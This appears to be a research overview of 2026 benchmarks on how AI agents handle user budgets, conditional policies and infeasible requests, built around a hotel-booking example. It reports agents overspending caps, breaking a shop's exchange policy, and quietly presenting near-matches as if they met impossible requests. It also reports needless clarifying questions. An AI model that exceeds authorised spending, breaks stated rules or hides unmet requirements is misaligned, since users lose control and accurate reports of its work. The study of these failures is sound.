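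A tester could easily build a direct test from the traveller's request. The tester could offer hotels with and without a car, first in the centre and then outside it, keeping the price and walking time the same within each pair. A faithful agent would change its choice about the car when the location changed, while an agent that adds up separate scores would make the same choice both times. The tester could also include packages that the preferences don't rank, to see whether the agent asks the user or invents a reason for choosing one.

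## Budgets and triggers an agent must track while it works

The $200 ceiling on the hotel applies to each option separately, so an agent can check it by looking at one price. A budget for the agent's own work is harder to follow because searches, paid data and computing time all count toward it. The agent has to keep a running total and stop before a step that would exceed the limit. Other rules depend on what a tool returns partway through the task, so the agent can't know at the start whether they will apply.

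### A $10 cap and calls at $3

Suppose the traveller lets the agent buy reports about hotels at $3 each but says to spend at most $10 on them. The table shows what each report is worth to the traveller and the total after buying it.

| Report | Worth to the traveller | Total spent | Worth more than $3? | Within $10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | $3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | yes | yes |
| 3 | $5 | $9 | yes | yes |
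| 4 | $4 | $12 | yes | no |
| 5 | $2 | $15 | no | no |

An agent that only weighs cost against benefit buys a report whenever

value > 3

It buys four reports and spends $12. The cap adds a test that the agent has to apply before every purchase:

spent so far + 3 ≤ 10

The fourth report would have been good value, but it fails the traveller's test, so a faithful agent stops at $9.

Making the agent more careful with money doesn't solve the problem. If it counted each dollar of spending as $1.50, it would buy only reports worth more than $4.50, and it would correctly stop after three. But if there were ten reports worth $5 each, it would buy all ten for $30. If there were three reports worth $4 each, it would buy none, even though each is worth more than its price and the cap leaves room for all three.

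An agent that makes a fourth purchase, taking its spending from $9 to $12, may have weighed costs against benefits and ignored the $10 cap. Or it may have checked only whether it had already spent $10, instead of whether the next purchase would fit. A tester could tell these two agents apart by making the fifth report worth $4 as well. The agent that ignores the cap would buy it, and the one that applies the wrong test would stop at $12.

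A cap also makes the order of purchases important. The traveller benefits most if the agent buys the three most valuable reports, but when a $4 report comes up first, the agent has to guess whether three better ones will follow.

### Fewer calls at higher prices, but still over budget

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a budget for web searches. The researchers gave six open models 500 requests to describe a named person, place or thing, some of them obscure. They set a budget of $10,000 for all 500 requests and varied the price of a search from nothing to $10,000. A model could afford to search for every request at prices up to $20, but at $50 it could afford only 200 searches.

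The models received the requests one at a time, along with the price of a search, the total budget, and the number of requests answered and searches made so far. One version of the prompt also gave the number of searches left. With that number, most models searched less as the price rose but still regularly exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept to the budget most closely, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 27B and another Qwen model often overspent even when a search cost more than $50.

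We would expect this from a model that treats a limit as a cost. Such a model would find fewer searches worthwhile at a higher price, but it would have no reason to stop at $10,000. Losing count can't explain the overspending in this version, because the prompt showed the models when they had no searches left.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that the models weighed costs against benefits. When the researchers left out the number of remaining searches, all six models failed to control their searching. The prompt still included the price, so a model that based its decisions on price should have behaved similarly in both versions. The count of remaining searches seems to have mattered more. The prompt also had rules limiting searches to cases where the models needed outside information, but none required them to stop when the budget ran out. A model that followed these rules and treated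 the budget as background information would keep searching for obscure names.

The models also didn't save their searches for the names where searching helped most. This was partly unavoidable, since they saw one request at a time without knowing what would come next. The budget results come only from open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

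### A bigger budget as a cue to spend more

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, tested whether agents spend more when a task requires it. Their benchmark has 304 tasks and a price for each tool. A search of local documents costs 18 units, reading a document costs 22, a web search costs 70, and a deep-research tool costs 260. They define a utility that combines a cost with a cap:

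- A correct answer within the budget is worth a fixed reward minus a charge for every unit spent.
- A wrong answer within the budget gets only the charge.
- Any run that exceeds the budget is worth minus infinity.

In 115 of the tasks, the agent needs deep research to find the answer, and completing all the necessary steps uses about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used deep research when the budget was 202 units, which was too little. It used deep research in only one task with a budget of 370 units and in three with a budget of 644. GPT-5.4 made no tool calls in 64–79% of its attempts, so the budget wasn't the main obstacle. In the main test, it often gave up or answered from memory.

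In one case, though, the problem was the order in which the model used its budget. GPT-5.4 had 480 units to find out which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. It used 228 units searching the local documents and the web, then reported that it didn't have enough evidence. Each step fit within the budget, but together they left 252 units, and the deep research it needed takes 260.

The researchers also varied the budget for 72 easy tasks, in which a cheap search is enough. The table shows how much the models spent on average:

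| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when they had larger budgets, although the tasks were just as easy. Gemini used deep research in 1.4% of tasks with either of the two smaller budgets, and in 19.4% with the largest. The models seem to treat the budget partly as a cue for how much work to do. This led to unnecessary spending here, though it can be sensible in ordinary life, since a client who offers $500 for research probably expects more than one who offers $50.

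Whether this is unfaithful depends on the request. A user who sets only a cap isn't asking the agent to save money, just as the traveller with the $200 ceiling wasn't asking for the cheapest hotel. An agent with 480 units may therefore use some of them to double-check its answer. That checking is wasteful under the benchmark's utility, which deducts for every unit used.

The failure is clearer with the smallest budget, 90 units, which Sonnet and Gemini exceeded on average. They did so even though they spent less than they did with larger budgets. As with the web searches, the limit affected how much the models spent but did not work as a stopping point.

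### Forecasting what the rest will cost

An agent can stay within a spending cap and still waste the money, for example by spending $9 on three reports when it needs four to answer a question and can't afford the fourth. To notice this in time, it has to forecast the remaining cost. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on such forecasts in *BAGEN*.

The models first worked on a task without a budget. The researchers then showed each model its own run up to a given step and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles and software problems, answering questions that required searching, and managing a simulated warehouse. Because the models did the work before anyone mentioned a budget, the results measure forecasting rather than obedience to a cap.

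The forecasts were poor. Even the best, from Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task, gave ranges that contained the true remaining cost only 50.2% of the time. For every model and every kind of task, ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. Models that were better at a task weren't necessarily better at predicting its cost. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 75.8% of the search questions, more than any other model, but only 23.1% of its ranges were right, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

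Forecasts that are too low lead an agent to start work it can't finish within its budget. The models also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget that the researchers applied afterwards. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings could be useful. If the agent had stopped the first time it declared a task impossible, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for them.) The share of tasks completed would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some warnings were wrong.

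Training on the puzzles improved a small Qwen model's judgement of whether it could finish much more than its estimates of how much more budget it would need. Its judgements were correct about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%, but its estimated ranges contained the true value only 47% of the time. For some budgets, simple arithmetic may predict spending as well as a model does. In the warehouse, a straight-line projection from past spending often predicted the total about as well as the models did.

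### Checking the whole plan before each call

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents a budget while they were working. They used 765 tasks that call for online tools, set a budget of 50 credits for each task, and gave the tools random prices between 5 and 50 credits. The table shows how often two models went over 50 credits:

| Model | No information about costs | Prices and a running total |
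|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 75.3% | 12.4% |

Telling the models about costs helped a lot, but GPT-4.1 mini still broke the budget in almost a third of the tasks. In one example, the user wanted Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent bought the cash flow for 38 credits, and the tool's reply showed that it had 12 left. It then wrote that it would use those 12 to fetch the balance sheet, which cost 23 and brought its total spending to 61.

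The agent in this example knew it had 12 credits left and apparently meant to stay within that limit, but it failed to compare that amount with the 23-credit price of the balance sheet. Deciding that the balance sheet was worth overspending by 11 credits would be a different mistake, even though it would lead to the same total.

The researchers' planner, called INTENT, prevents this mistake by checking every call before the agent makes it:

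1. The agent proposes a call.
2. A separate model, trained on earlier tool results, plays out the rest of the agent's plan as if every call returned what the agent wanted.
3. Another model estimates the chance p that each call will really work. The planner divides the call's price by p because an agent that keeps retrying needs 1/p attempts on average.
4. The planner adds up these expected costs and allows the call only if it is affordable now and the whole plan fits the remaining budget:

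γ × (price₁/p₁ + price₂/p₂ + …) ≤ credits left

Here γ (gamma) sets how cautious the planner is. If a plan fails the test, the planner blocks the call and shows the agent the expected costs so the agent can try something else.

In the Google example, the planner gave the 38-credit tool a 35% chance of working, so its expected cost was about 109 credits. The agent then suggested a tool that cost 7 credits but had a 2% chance of working, for an expected cost of about 350. The planner blocked both. It allowed a third tool at 9 credits, followed by the income statement for 11 and the balance sheet for 23, for a total of 43.

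With the INTENT planner, neither model ever exceeded the budget. Any system that blocks unaffordable calls will achieve this, and the three other blocking methods in the study did too, so the result isn't evidence of better forecasting. The planner's advantage was a higher success rate. GPT-4.1 mini completed 63.8% of the tasks with INTENT, compared with 30.9% when it only had information about costs and 45–53% with the other blocking methods.

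Looking several steps ahead accounts for only a small part of this. When the researchers applied the test to the next call alone, the model still completed 60.2% of the tasks. GPT-4.1 mini and the planner together also used 1.7 times as many tokens as the model did without any information about costs.

### Rules that depend on what a tool returns

Suppose the traveller says, "If my flight moves to after 22:00, switch me to a hotel with a 24-hour desk." The agent books D for an 18:00 landing. On the day of travel, a flight-status tool returns a new landing time of 23:30. The agent should cancel D and book E. It could fail by not checking the flight again, or by reading the new time without recognising that it triggers the rule.

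The τ-bench (tau-bench) family of benchmarks tests rules like this in customer service. A language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent has a written policy and tools that can read and change the company's database. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), the agent passes if it leaves the database in the same state that a correct series of tool calls would, whichever calls it made to get there.

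One rule for the shop allows an exchange only if the order's status is "delivered". A faithful agent would follow it like this:

1. The customer asks to exchange an item.
2. The agent looks up the order, and the tool returns its status.
3. If the status is "delivered", the agent can go ahead with the exchange. For any other status, it refuses.
4. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the target state.

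An agent fails if it exchanges an order still in transit, because it has changed something it shouldn't have, or if it refuses to exchange a delivered order, because the change is missing. So this method can catch both an agent that ignores a condition and one that applies a restriction too widely, which AGENTIF's scoring can't do. But it can miss some attempts to break a rule. If the exchange tool rejects the order, the database stays the same and the agent may still pass.

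*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a violation of this rule that the researchers found by reading GPT-4o's conversations. The agent tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed although the order no longer had the status "delivered". The researchers think agents make such mistakes because they lose track of earlier information in long conversations.

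They also found that some tasks failed for other reasons, such as the agent changing the wrong item or treating an exchange as a return, or the simulated customer not following its own instructions. A success rate counts all failures alike, so it can't show how many came from broken rules. No one seems to have published that share for current models.

### Current scores on the τ-bench family

The phone-company tasks are now close to solved. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a public leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Scores on the airline tasks are lower, with Claude Fable 5 leading OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* at 80.2% on 22 October 2026. A newer set of banking tasks seems much harder, at least for one recent model. According to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 scored 94.7% on the phone-company tasks, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on shop and 38.1%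 on banking.

Some failures are caused by errors in the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, another leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Keren and colleagues therefore used corrected tasks for comparison when they built τᶜ-Bench, a harder version that requires more varied combinations of tools. Its customers may demand something the policy forbids or give wrong information. Its databases contain misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats, so an agent has to read tool results carefully.

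The table gives the share of tasks that three models completed, first on the corrected tasks and then on the harder ones, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |

High scores on the older tasks therefore don't guarantee that an agent will handle less cooperative customers or confusing records. Scores also depend heavily on which model plays the customer. GPT-5.2 completed 92% of the corrected shop tasks when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, but 69% when another copy of GPT-5.2 did. Small differences between models on separate leaderboards are very weak evidence that one model is better.

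### Limits that appear only when a plan breaks them

In the τ-bench tasks, the agent has the policy from the start and has to find out whether a rule applies. In other tasks, the agent learns about a rule only after it proposes something that breaks it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has hidden limits on what is available and what the user will accept. There might be no iron in the house, and the user might worry about tools that produce a lot of heat.

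When a plan breaks a hidden limit, the agent learns about that limit and has to revise the plan. The task ends when a plan meets every limit or the agent runs out of turns. It also ends if the agent spends two turns in a row breaking only limits it already knows, which happened in 17.9% of tasks on average.

To succeed, the final plan must meet every limit and also get good ratings from language-model judges for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. These are the results for four of the ten models:

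| Model | Final plan meets every limit | Plan is also good enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |

Most failures in this table, including about two-thirds of GPT-5's and almost nine-tenths of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, came from plans that met the limits but weren't good enough. So a low overall score here is weak evidence that a model ignores limits, as it was for the shopping tasks in which agents kept to the budget but chose unsuitable products.

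The agents broke some limits because they forgot them. When the researchers repeated all the known limits at every turn, the share of plans that met every limit typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. But overall success improved by less than three points for three of the four models they tried this on, so the reminders didn't make it much easier to find a good plan within the limits.

In another experiment, the models got feedback on the weaknesses of plans that met every limit but had poor ratings. Revision raised overall success by around 10 points, but it also made some plans break limits they had previously met. The share of plans that met every limit fell by roughly 40 points for two open models and 20 for two proprietary ones.

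The models could be pursuing only one objective, giving up limits in exchange for better ratings. The researchers suggest instead that models focus too much on the latest feedback and neglect what they learned earlier. A tester could separate these explanations by repeating the known limits next to the feedback. If the models then kept to the limits, they had probably just neglected them before. If they still broke them, it would be more likely that they were trading the limits for better ratings.

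## When no option meets every requirement

Suppose the traveller lands at 23:30 and adds another limit, "no more than five minutes' walk". None of the six hotels is acceptable now, because A and D have no night desk, B costs $205, and C, E and F are too far away. Being able to rank acceptable hotels correctly doesn't help the agent here.

Changing any one of the three requirements would make a booking possible:

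| Change | Hotel | Price | Minutes on foot | 24-hour desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the ceiling by $5 | B | $205 | 3 | yes |
| Allow a nine-minute walk | E | $185 | 9 | yes |
| Drop the night desk | D | $198 | 5 | no |

(Dropping the night desk requirement also allows A, but D is rated higher.) Each of these changes is a relaxation, which means loosening a requirement because no option meets them all.

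### Conflicts and repairs

A minimal conflict is a set of requirements that no option fully meets, though if the user gave up any one of them, some option would meet the rest. The price ceiling, the walking limit and the night desk form a minimal conflict. The agent can use this conflict to see which requirements are worth discussing. If the traveller had also asked for wifi and every hotel had it, wifi wouldn't be part of the conflict, and dropping that requirement wouldn't help.

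A request can contain several minimal conflicts, and a repair has to resolve all of them. Suppose the traveller also wants a guest rating of at least 9.5. Only F is rated that highly, and it's 11 minutes away, so the rating and the walking limit conflict on their own. The original three requirements still conflict. The walking limit is the only requirement in both conflicts, so relaxing it is the only single change that works, and the agent should suggest F.

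A minimum-cost repair is the cheapest permitted change that leaves at least one acceptable option:

minimise cost(change), subject to at least one option meeting the changed requirements

Choosing among the three repairs requires a way to compare them, and the traveller hasn't given one. If we count the requirements that change, all three tie. If we compare percentage changes, raising the $200 limit by 2.5% is better than extending the walk by 80%, but a missing night desk can't be expressed as a percentage. Even a small percentage increase can matter a lot if the $200 limit is strict. The requirements define which hotels are acceptable, but not which requirement to relax.

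### When a stated priority settles it

If the traveller had said, "If nothing fits, go over budget first," B would be the faithful choice. If they had ranked the night desk first, the price second and the walk last, the agent should book E, which has a night desk and stays within the price limit.

"Walking time matters most" is less clear. The traveller used it to rank acceptable hotels, not to say which limit to break. It's a reason to avoid E and, since B is closer than D, to recommend B. But the agent can't infer from it whether the traveller would rather pay $5 too much or risk a locked door, so it's weak permission to book B without asking.

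Even "go over budget first" leaves open how far over the agent may go. Suppose there were also a $900 hotel, one minute's walk from the venue, with a night desk. An agent that dropped the ceiling completely would book it, because it has the shortest walk. The traveller probably meant the agent to raise the ceiling only as far as necessary, which would mean booking B at $205.

### Act, ask or relax

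An agent that isn't sure what to do can book anyway, ask the user about their preferences, or suggest relaxing a requirement. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions for each. The agent should act if some option is right under every preference the user might have. It should ask if each possible preference has a best option but no option is best under all of them. If no option meets the requirements, it should suggest relaxing a requirement, since learning more about the user's preferences can't make any option feasible.

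Suppose the traveller had forgotten to say whether guest rating or price breaks ties:

| Request | If rating breaks ties | If price breaks ties | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early landing | D | A | ask |
| Late landing | E | E | book E |
| Late landing, at most five minutes' walk | none | none | propose a relaxation |

The same information is missing in all three cases, but it matters only in the first.

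The benchmark tests this with matched pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair involve the same kind of uncertainty, but the model should act in one and intervene in the other, by asking the user a question or proposing to relax a requirement. In one pair, four residents are choosing an apartment. With a maximum rent of 10,000 and a maximum commute of 18 minutes, exactly one apartment qualifies, so the model should choose it. With a maximum rent of 7,000, no apartment qualifies, and the model can propose raising the rent limit to 10,000 or the commute limit to 52 minutes.

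Other tasks involve scheduling meetings, allocating objects to people and matching two groups. Exact solvers compute the right decision for each of the 4,320 tasks, and fixed programs check the answers instead of a language model. Half the tasks call for action and half for an intervention.

| Model | Right decisions | Wrong when it should act | Wrong when it should intervene | Pairs with both right |
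|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.57% | 14.0% | 0.8% | 85.56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.50% | 11.3% | 5.7% | 83.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.25% | 21.7% | 3.8% | 76.39% |

GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on tasks where it should have acted. It identified all 720 infeasible requests but failed to act on 131 of the 720 matching feasible requests, so it too often treated feasible requests as if something had to change.

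Its accuracy depended heavily on the task. It was right on 97.8% of the apartment tasks, which are the most like booking a hotel, and on 81.4% of the object allocations. Even a low rate of needless interruptions could annoy users, though, because most everyday requests probably have an acceptable answer. If 950 of 1,000 requests had one and an agent interrupted the user on 4% of those, there would be 38 needless interruptions and at most 50 useful ones.

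### How the test asks for the answer

The original prompts described the required answer only loosely. For example, they called a question a "structured clarification object when applicable". In another experiment with 540 new pairs, the researchers also tested a version of the prompts that specified what each kind of answer had to contain. A question had to name the person and the two options to compare, and a relaxation had to give the new limit and the option it allowed.

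With these instructions, the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right rose from 76.67% to 98.33%. Only one of its original answers was unreadable, so formatting errors can't explain the difference. The model made different decisions when the instructions specified exactly what its answer had to include.

Almost all of this gain came from tasks with missing information. GPT-6 Astra's score on pairs about missing preferences rose from 43.9% to 97.8%. Its score on pairs about infeasible requirements was already perfect with the loose instructions, so the gain doesn't measure its ability to recognise when a requirement must be relaxed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the clearer instructions raised the score on infeasible requirements from 78.9% to 97.2%.

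The effect was smaller on a sample of the benchmark's original tasks, where GPT-6 Astra's score on pairs rose from 85.7% to 89.2%. The score reached 95.2% when the model also had to give evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. The decision depends on that evidence, so asking for it may have made the model do a check it would otherwise have skipped.

A score on this benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Travellers won't write such detailed instructions, so the higher scores may overstate how well a model would handle an ordinary request. But a company that builds a booking agent could put those instructions in the agent's prompt.

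A model can also make the right decision but give an unusable answer. With the loose instructions, none of GPT-6 Astra's 720 relaxations passed the full check, because the model left the field for the resulting action empty. The prompt caused most of this problem, and clearer instructions raised the share of fully correct answers across all tasks from 50.8% to 94.4%. But some failures were real mistakes. In one task, two people each had to receive the same object. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly proposed dropping one person's claim, but then gave the object to the other person and to a third.

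### Guessing which requirement matters least

The apartment tasks accept either a higher rent or a longer commute, so they don't test whether a model can tell which the residents would prefer. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests this with 122 requests for cars. Besides some basic requirements such as the make, each request has two or four that no car in the catalogue meets together. A simulated user has a hidden weight for each requirement and a short personal description that hints at the weights. The agent should find out what the user wants, drop the requirement with the lowest weight and recommend the best remaining car.

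Kurmaz compares three ways to infer the weights:

- **Local weighting:** The agent asks about each requirement separately and scores its importance from that answer alone.
- **Global weighting:** The agent reads the whole conversation at the end and weighs all the requirements at once.
- **Pairwise ranking:** The agent compares the requirements two at a time and drops the one that wins least often.

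There are also two methods that ignore the user's priorities. The greedy one drops whichever requirement leaves the fewest cars, as long as it leaves at least one. The other works like a solver, detecting the conflict and making a small change that resolves it. The table shows how often each method dropped the right requirement with Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Method | Four requirements, only one repair works | Four requirements, any repair works | Two requirements, any repair works |
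|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 46% | 55% | 63% |
| Global weighting | 66% | 40% | 66% |
| Pairwise ranking | 49% | 13% | 49% |
| Greedy | 44% | 13% | 49% |
| Solver-style | 15% | 10% | 22% |

When any of four repairs works, an agent that picked one at random would be right 25% of the time. The solver-style method was right less often, although it almost always found a car. Kurmaz attributes this to the method changing whatever is easiest to change, which may not be what the user cares about least.

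Some of the errors happened before the agent had to choose a repair. With pairwise ranking, the model found a car without relaxing anything in 30% of the requests in the middle column. No car meets all the requirements, so it must have missed or misrecorded at least one. In the first column's requests, only one requirement can be dropped, so any method that finds a car by dropping a single requirement should drop the right one. The solver-style method found a car after a relaxation in 95% of these requests but was right in only 15%, so it was probably often working from the wrong requirements.

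With local weighting, Qwen3-8B's final recommendation was the intended car in 44% to 59% of requests, depending on the column, compared with about 25% with global weighting.

Kurmaz then trained the model on examples of good answers and good repairs. With local weighting, the model got the right requirement in 52% of test requests, up from 44%, and the right car in 48%, up from 36%. With global weighting, it got the right requirement in 56%, up from 40%, and the right car in 36%, up from 28%. The test set seems to have had only 25 requests, so the difference between 52% and 56% is one request.

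All the models in this study have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones may guess much better. But an agent that is right about half the time shouldn't relax a requirement without telling the user.

### Losing other requirements on the second search

When the user agrees to change a requirement, the agent has to search again with the new one and keep all the others. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 240 conversations about social services in Indiana, such as food banks and housing support. In half of them, no service matches the simulated user's preferred place, time or contact method. The user has an acceptable alternative but mentions it only if the agent asks whether that requirement can change.

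The table shows how often five of the seven models recommended exactly the right services:

| Model | Original requirements work | A requirement has to change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.50% | 55.83% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 82.50% | 52.50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.17% | 45.00% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.00% | 38.33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.83% | 30.00% |

The agents made three kinds of mistake. Some gave up after an empty search, some broadened the search too much, and some dropped earlier requirements when they tried again. With the hotel request, for example, an agent might get permission to spend $205 and then leave out the night desk. Li, Sun and colleagues don't report how common each mistake was. But the share of conversations in which GPT-5.4's searches matched all the user's requirements fell from 49% to 28%, so lost or wrongly recorded requirements were clearly a large part of the problem.

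The agents failed even though they had instructions to ask what could change and to keep everything else the user had told them. The limit of eight turns per conversation may have contributed. GPT-5.4 used 7.0 turns on average when a requirement had to change, compared with 5.5 otherwise, and probably ran out of turns in some cases. The limit is less likely to explain the failures of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which used only 4.7 turns on average.

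Forgetting requirements may be mainly a problem in long conversations. Li, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 540 tasks that required asking a question or relaxing a requirement, and told it the outcome after a valid first step. It completed 99.07% of them. Those tasks take only two turns and state all the facts at the start, whereas an agent in *HoosierHelp* has to collect the requirements one by one.

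### Noticing a conflict but not mentioning it

Some requests are impossible to meet because their requirements contradict each other. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on contradictory writing tasks, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. The best models did well when asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that is lowered by both missed conflicts and false alarms.

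Claude's main weakness seems to have been reporting conflicts that weren't there. It scored 88.5% on five of the nine types of conflict. A model would get that score if it found all 100 conflicts but also wrongly reported conflicts in 26 of 100 consistent instructions.

The models rarely mentioned conflicts when they were simply carrying out the instructions. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about the problem in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and explaining its own solution in 9%.

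When models didn't mention a conflict, they tended to follow the later of the two constraints. The researchers checked this by putting the same added constraint before or after the one it contradicted. Following the later one makes sense if the user has changed their mind, but not if both constraints are part of a single instruction. In the hotel request, a model that did this would keep the five-minute limit just because the traveller mentioned it last.

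These models are old, and the evidence for some newer models is more encouraging. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 86 everyday tasks. When requirements conflicted, the larger GPT and Claude models generally explained the problem and offered a workable alternative. Qwen models and especially Google's more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. A language model classified the behaviour and agreed with most human annotators in 84% of the cases used to check it, so small differences between models may not be real.

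An agent can also notice that no option fits and still not tell the user. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), an agent had to open a 1024 × 1024 canvas in a drawing app. It recognised that this size wasn't available and clicked the closest square option. The room with two double beds in *First Things First* and the assumed used camera in *TurnFlow* were also near matches that a model presented as if they met an impossible request.

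An agent that collapsed every requirement into one objective would make silent repairs like these. Some option always scores highest, so an agent that chooses by score has no reason to notice that none is acceptable. With the earlier score, which counted each dollar over $200 as an extra minute of walking, the agent would book B without discovering a conflict. But the agent with the canvas did notice the missing size, so a silent repair isn't good evidence that an agent uses a single score. Models may also have learned that users prefer a finished task to a report that it can't be done.

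### Is it better to ask or to act?

Telling models to look for conflicts doesn't fully solve this, because they also ask needless questions. In a test by He and colleagues, a prompt told four models to check for conflicts and ask for clarification when they found one. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions with one conflict, up from 1%, but also on 40% of those with none. Across the four models, the rate of needless questions ranged from 22% to 53%. Many users would probably rather make the booking themselves than deal with that many needless questions.

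The rule from *Ask, Relax, or Act?* avoids needless questions in principle, but it ignores what a question costs. It tells the agent to ask whenever the answer would change the choice, even if the choice hardly matters. A simple alternative is to ask when

(chance of choosing the wrong repair) × (harm from the wrong repair) > cost of asking

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the traveller would choose B, a wrong booking would cost them $40, and answering a message takes $2 worth of their time. Guessing has an expected cost of $12, so the agent should ask. It should book B without asking only if it's at least 95% sure. If the choice were between two brands of batteries and a mistake would cost $1, the agent should pick one and tell the user what it changed. These numbers are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them.

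People also differ in how much they mind being asked a question. Song and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants to limit a child's tablet use. Some parents would welcome a question about which device it is, and others would just want a quick answer. In *HoosierHelp*, GPT-5.4 was right 81% of the time with both impatient and cooperative users. But the impatient users were simulated, and they still answered the questions they complained about, while real ones might leave.

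An agent can reduce the burden on the user by asking only once and making the question easy to answer. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) describes a system that finds at least one way to relax the requirements for every conflict, favours the smallest change that works, and presents all the conflicts together. For the hotel request, the agent could write, "No hotel within five minutes has a night desk for $200 or less. B has one and is three minutes away, but costs $205. E costs $185 but is nine minutes away. D is within budget and five minutes away, but has no night desk. Shall I book B?" The traveller can see which requirement each hotel fails to meet and can reply with one word.

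This doesn't work if nobody is there to reply. In a "Human Not Present" purchase, the agent isn't authorised to book any of the six hotels, because none meets the constraints the traveller approved. Buying nothing could leave the traveller without a room at midnight, which may be worse than any of the three repairs. The agent can prevent this by running a search while the traveller is still setting up the request. If the search finds nothing, the agent can ask straight away which requirement to relax and by how much. If it finds only one or two hotels, the agent can ask the same question in case they sell out.

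## Working out which decision rule an agent used

Many of the failures described so far would make sense if agents quietly replaced a request's limits, priorities and conditions with one overall score. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Agents break users' limits and priorities.
2. They do so when another option offers enough in return, so the breaks follow trade-offs.
3. Agents must therefore be choosing by one overall score.

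There is plenty of evidence for the first step, but it doesn't show the cause. GPT-5.4 broke a client's 15% limit on a single asset because it got the arithmetic wrong, and the travel agents in COMPASS often missed the best packages because they searched too little. Other cases look more like trade-offs. For example, some models made fewer web searches as the price rose but still overspent.

The third step is trivially true, because some score fits any consistent ranking of a list of hotels, including a faithful agent's. So evidence for collapse has to show that agents choose hotels that break a limit when those hotels are better enough in other ways, and that a bigger violation requires a bigger advantage.

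### What one booking can show

A single booking fits too many rules to show this. For the early landing, every hotel on the list has at least two explanations:

| Booking | Rules that lead to it |
|---|---|
| A | stop at the first acceptable hotel, or minimise walking time and drop the tie-break |
| B | let other merits outweigh the price limit, or forget the limit |
| C | minimise price, or stop early in a list sorted by price |
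| D | follow the request, or take the most expensive hotel within the limit |
| E | apply the night-desk rule to every landing, or never find A and D |
| F | put guest rating first, or trade walking time against ratings |

A tester can separate the two explanations for hotel A by moving C to the top of the list. An agent that stops early will then book C, while one that has dropped the tie-break will still book A or D. The two explanations for B matter most for the collapse claim, but they are harder to separate. B is the closest hotel, so an agent that no longer applies the limit will book it without weighing its closeness against the extra $5.

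A single booking can still rule out a decision rule. An agent using the weighted sum from the start of the hotel example, in which every dollar counts the same, can never book D. B costs $7 more than D and is two minutes closer, so an agent that prefers D to B must value a minute of walking at less than $3.50. C costs $78 less than D and is seven minutes further away, so an agent that prefers D to C must value a minute at more than $11. No value meets both conditions. Giving weight to ratings and night desks can't explain the booking either, because B and C are better than D on both.

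The same reasoning rules out A and E, so an agent using this weighted sum can only book B, C or F. An agent that books D must have used some other rule. That rule could still be a single score, such as one that penalises only the dollars above $200.

### Improving the over-limit hotel step by step

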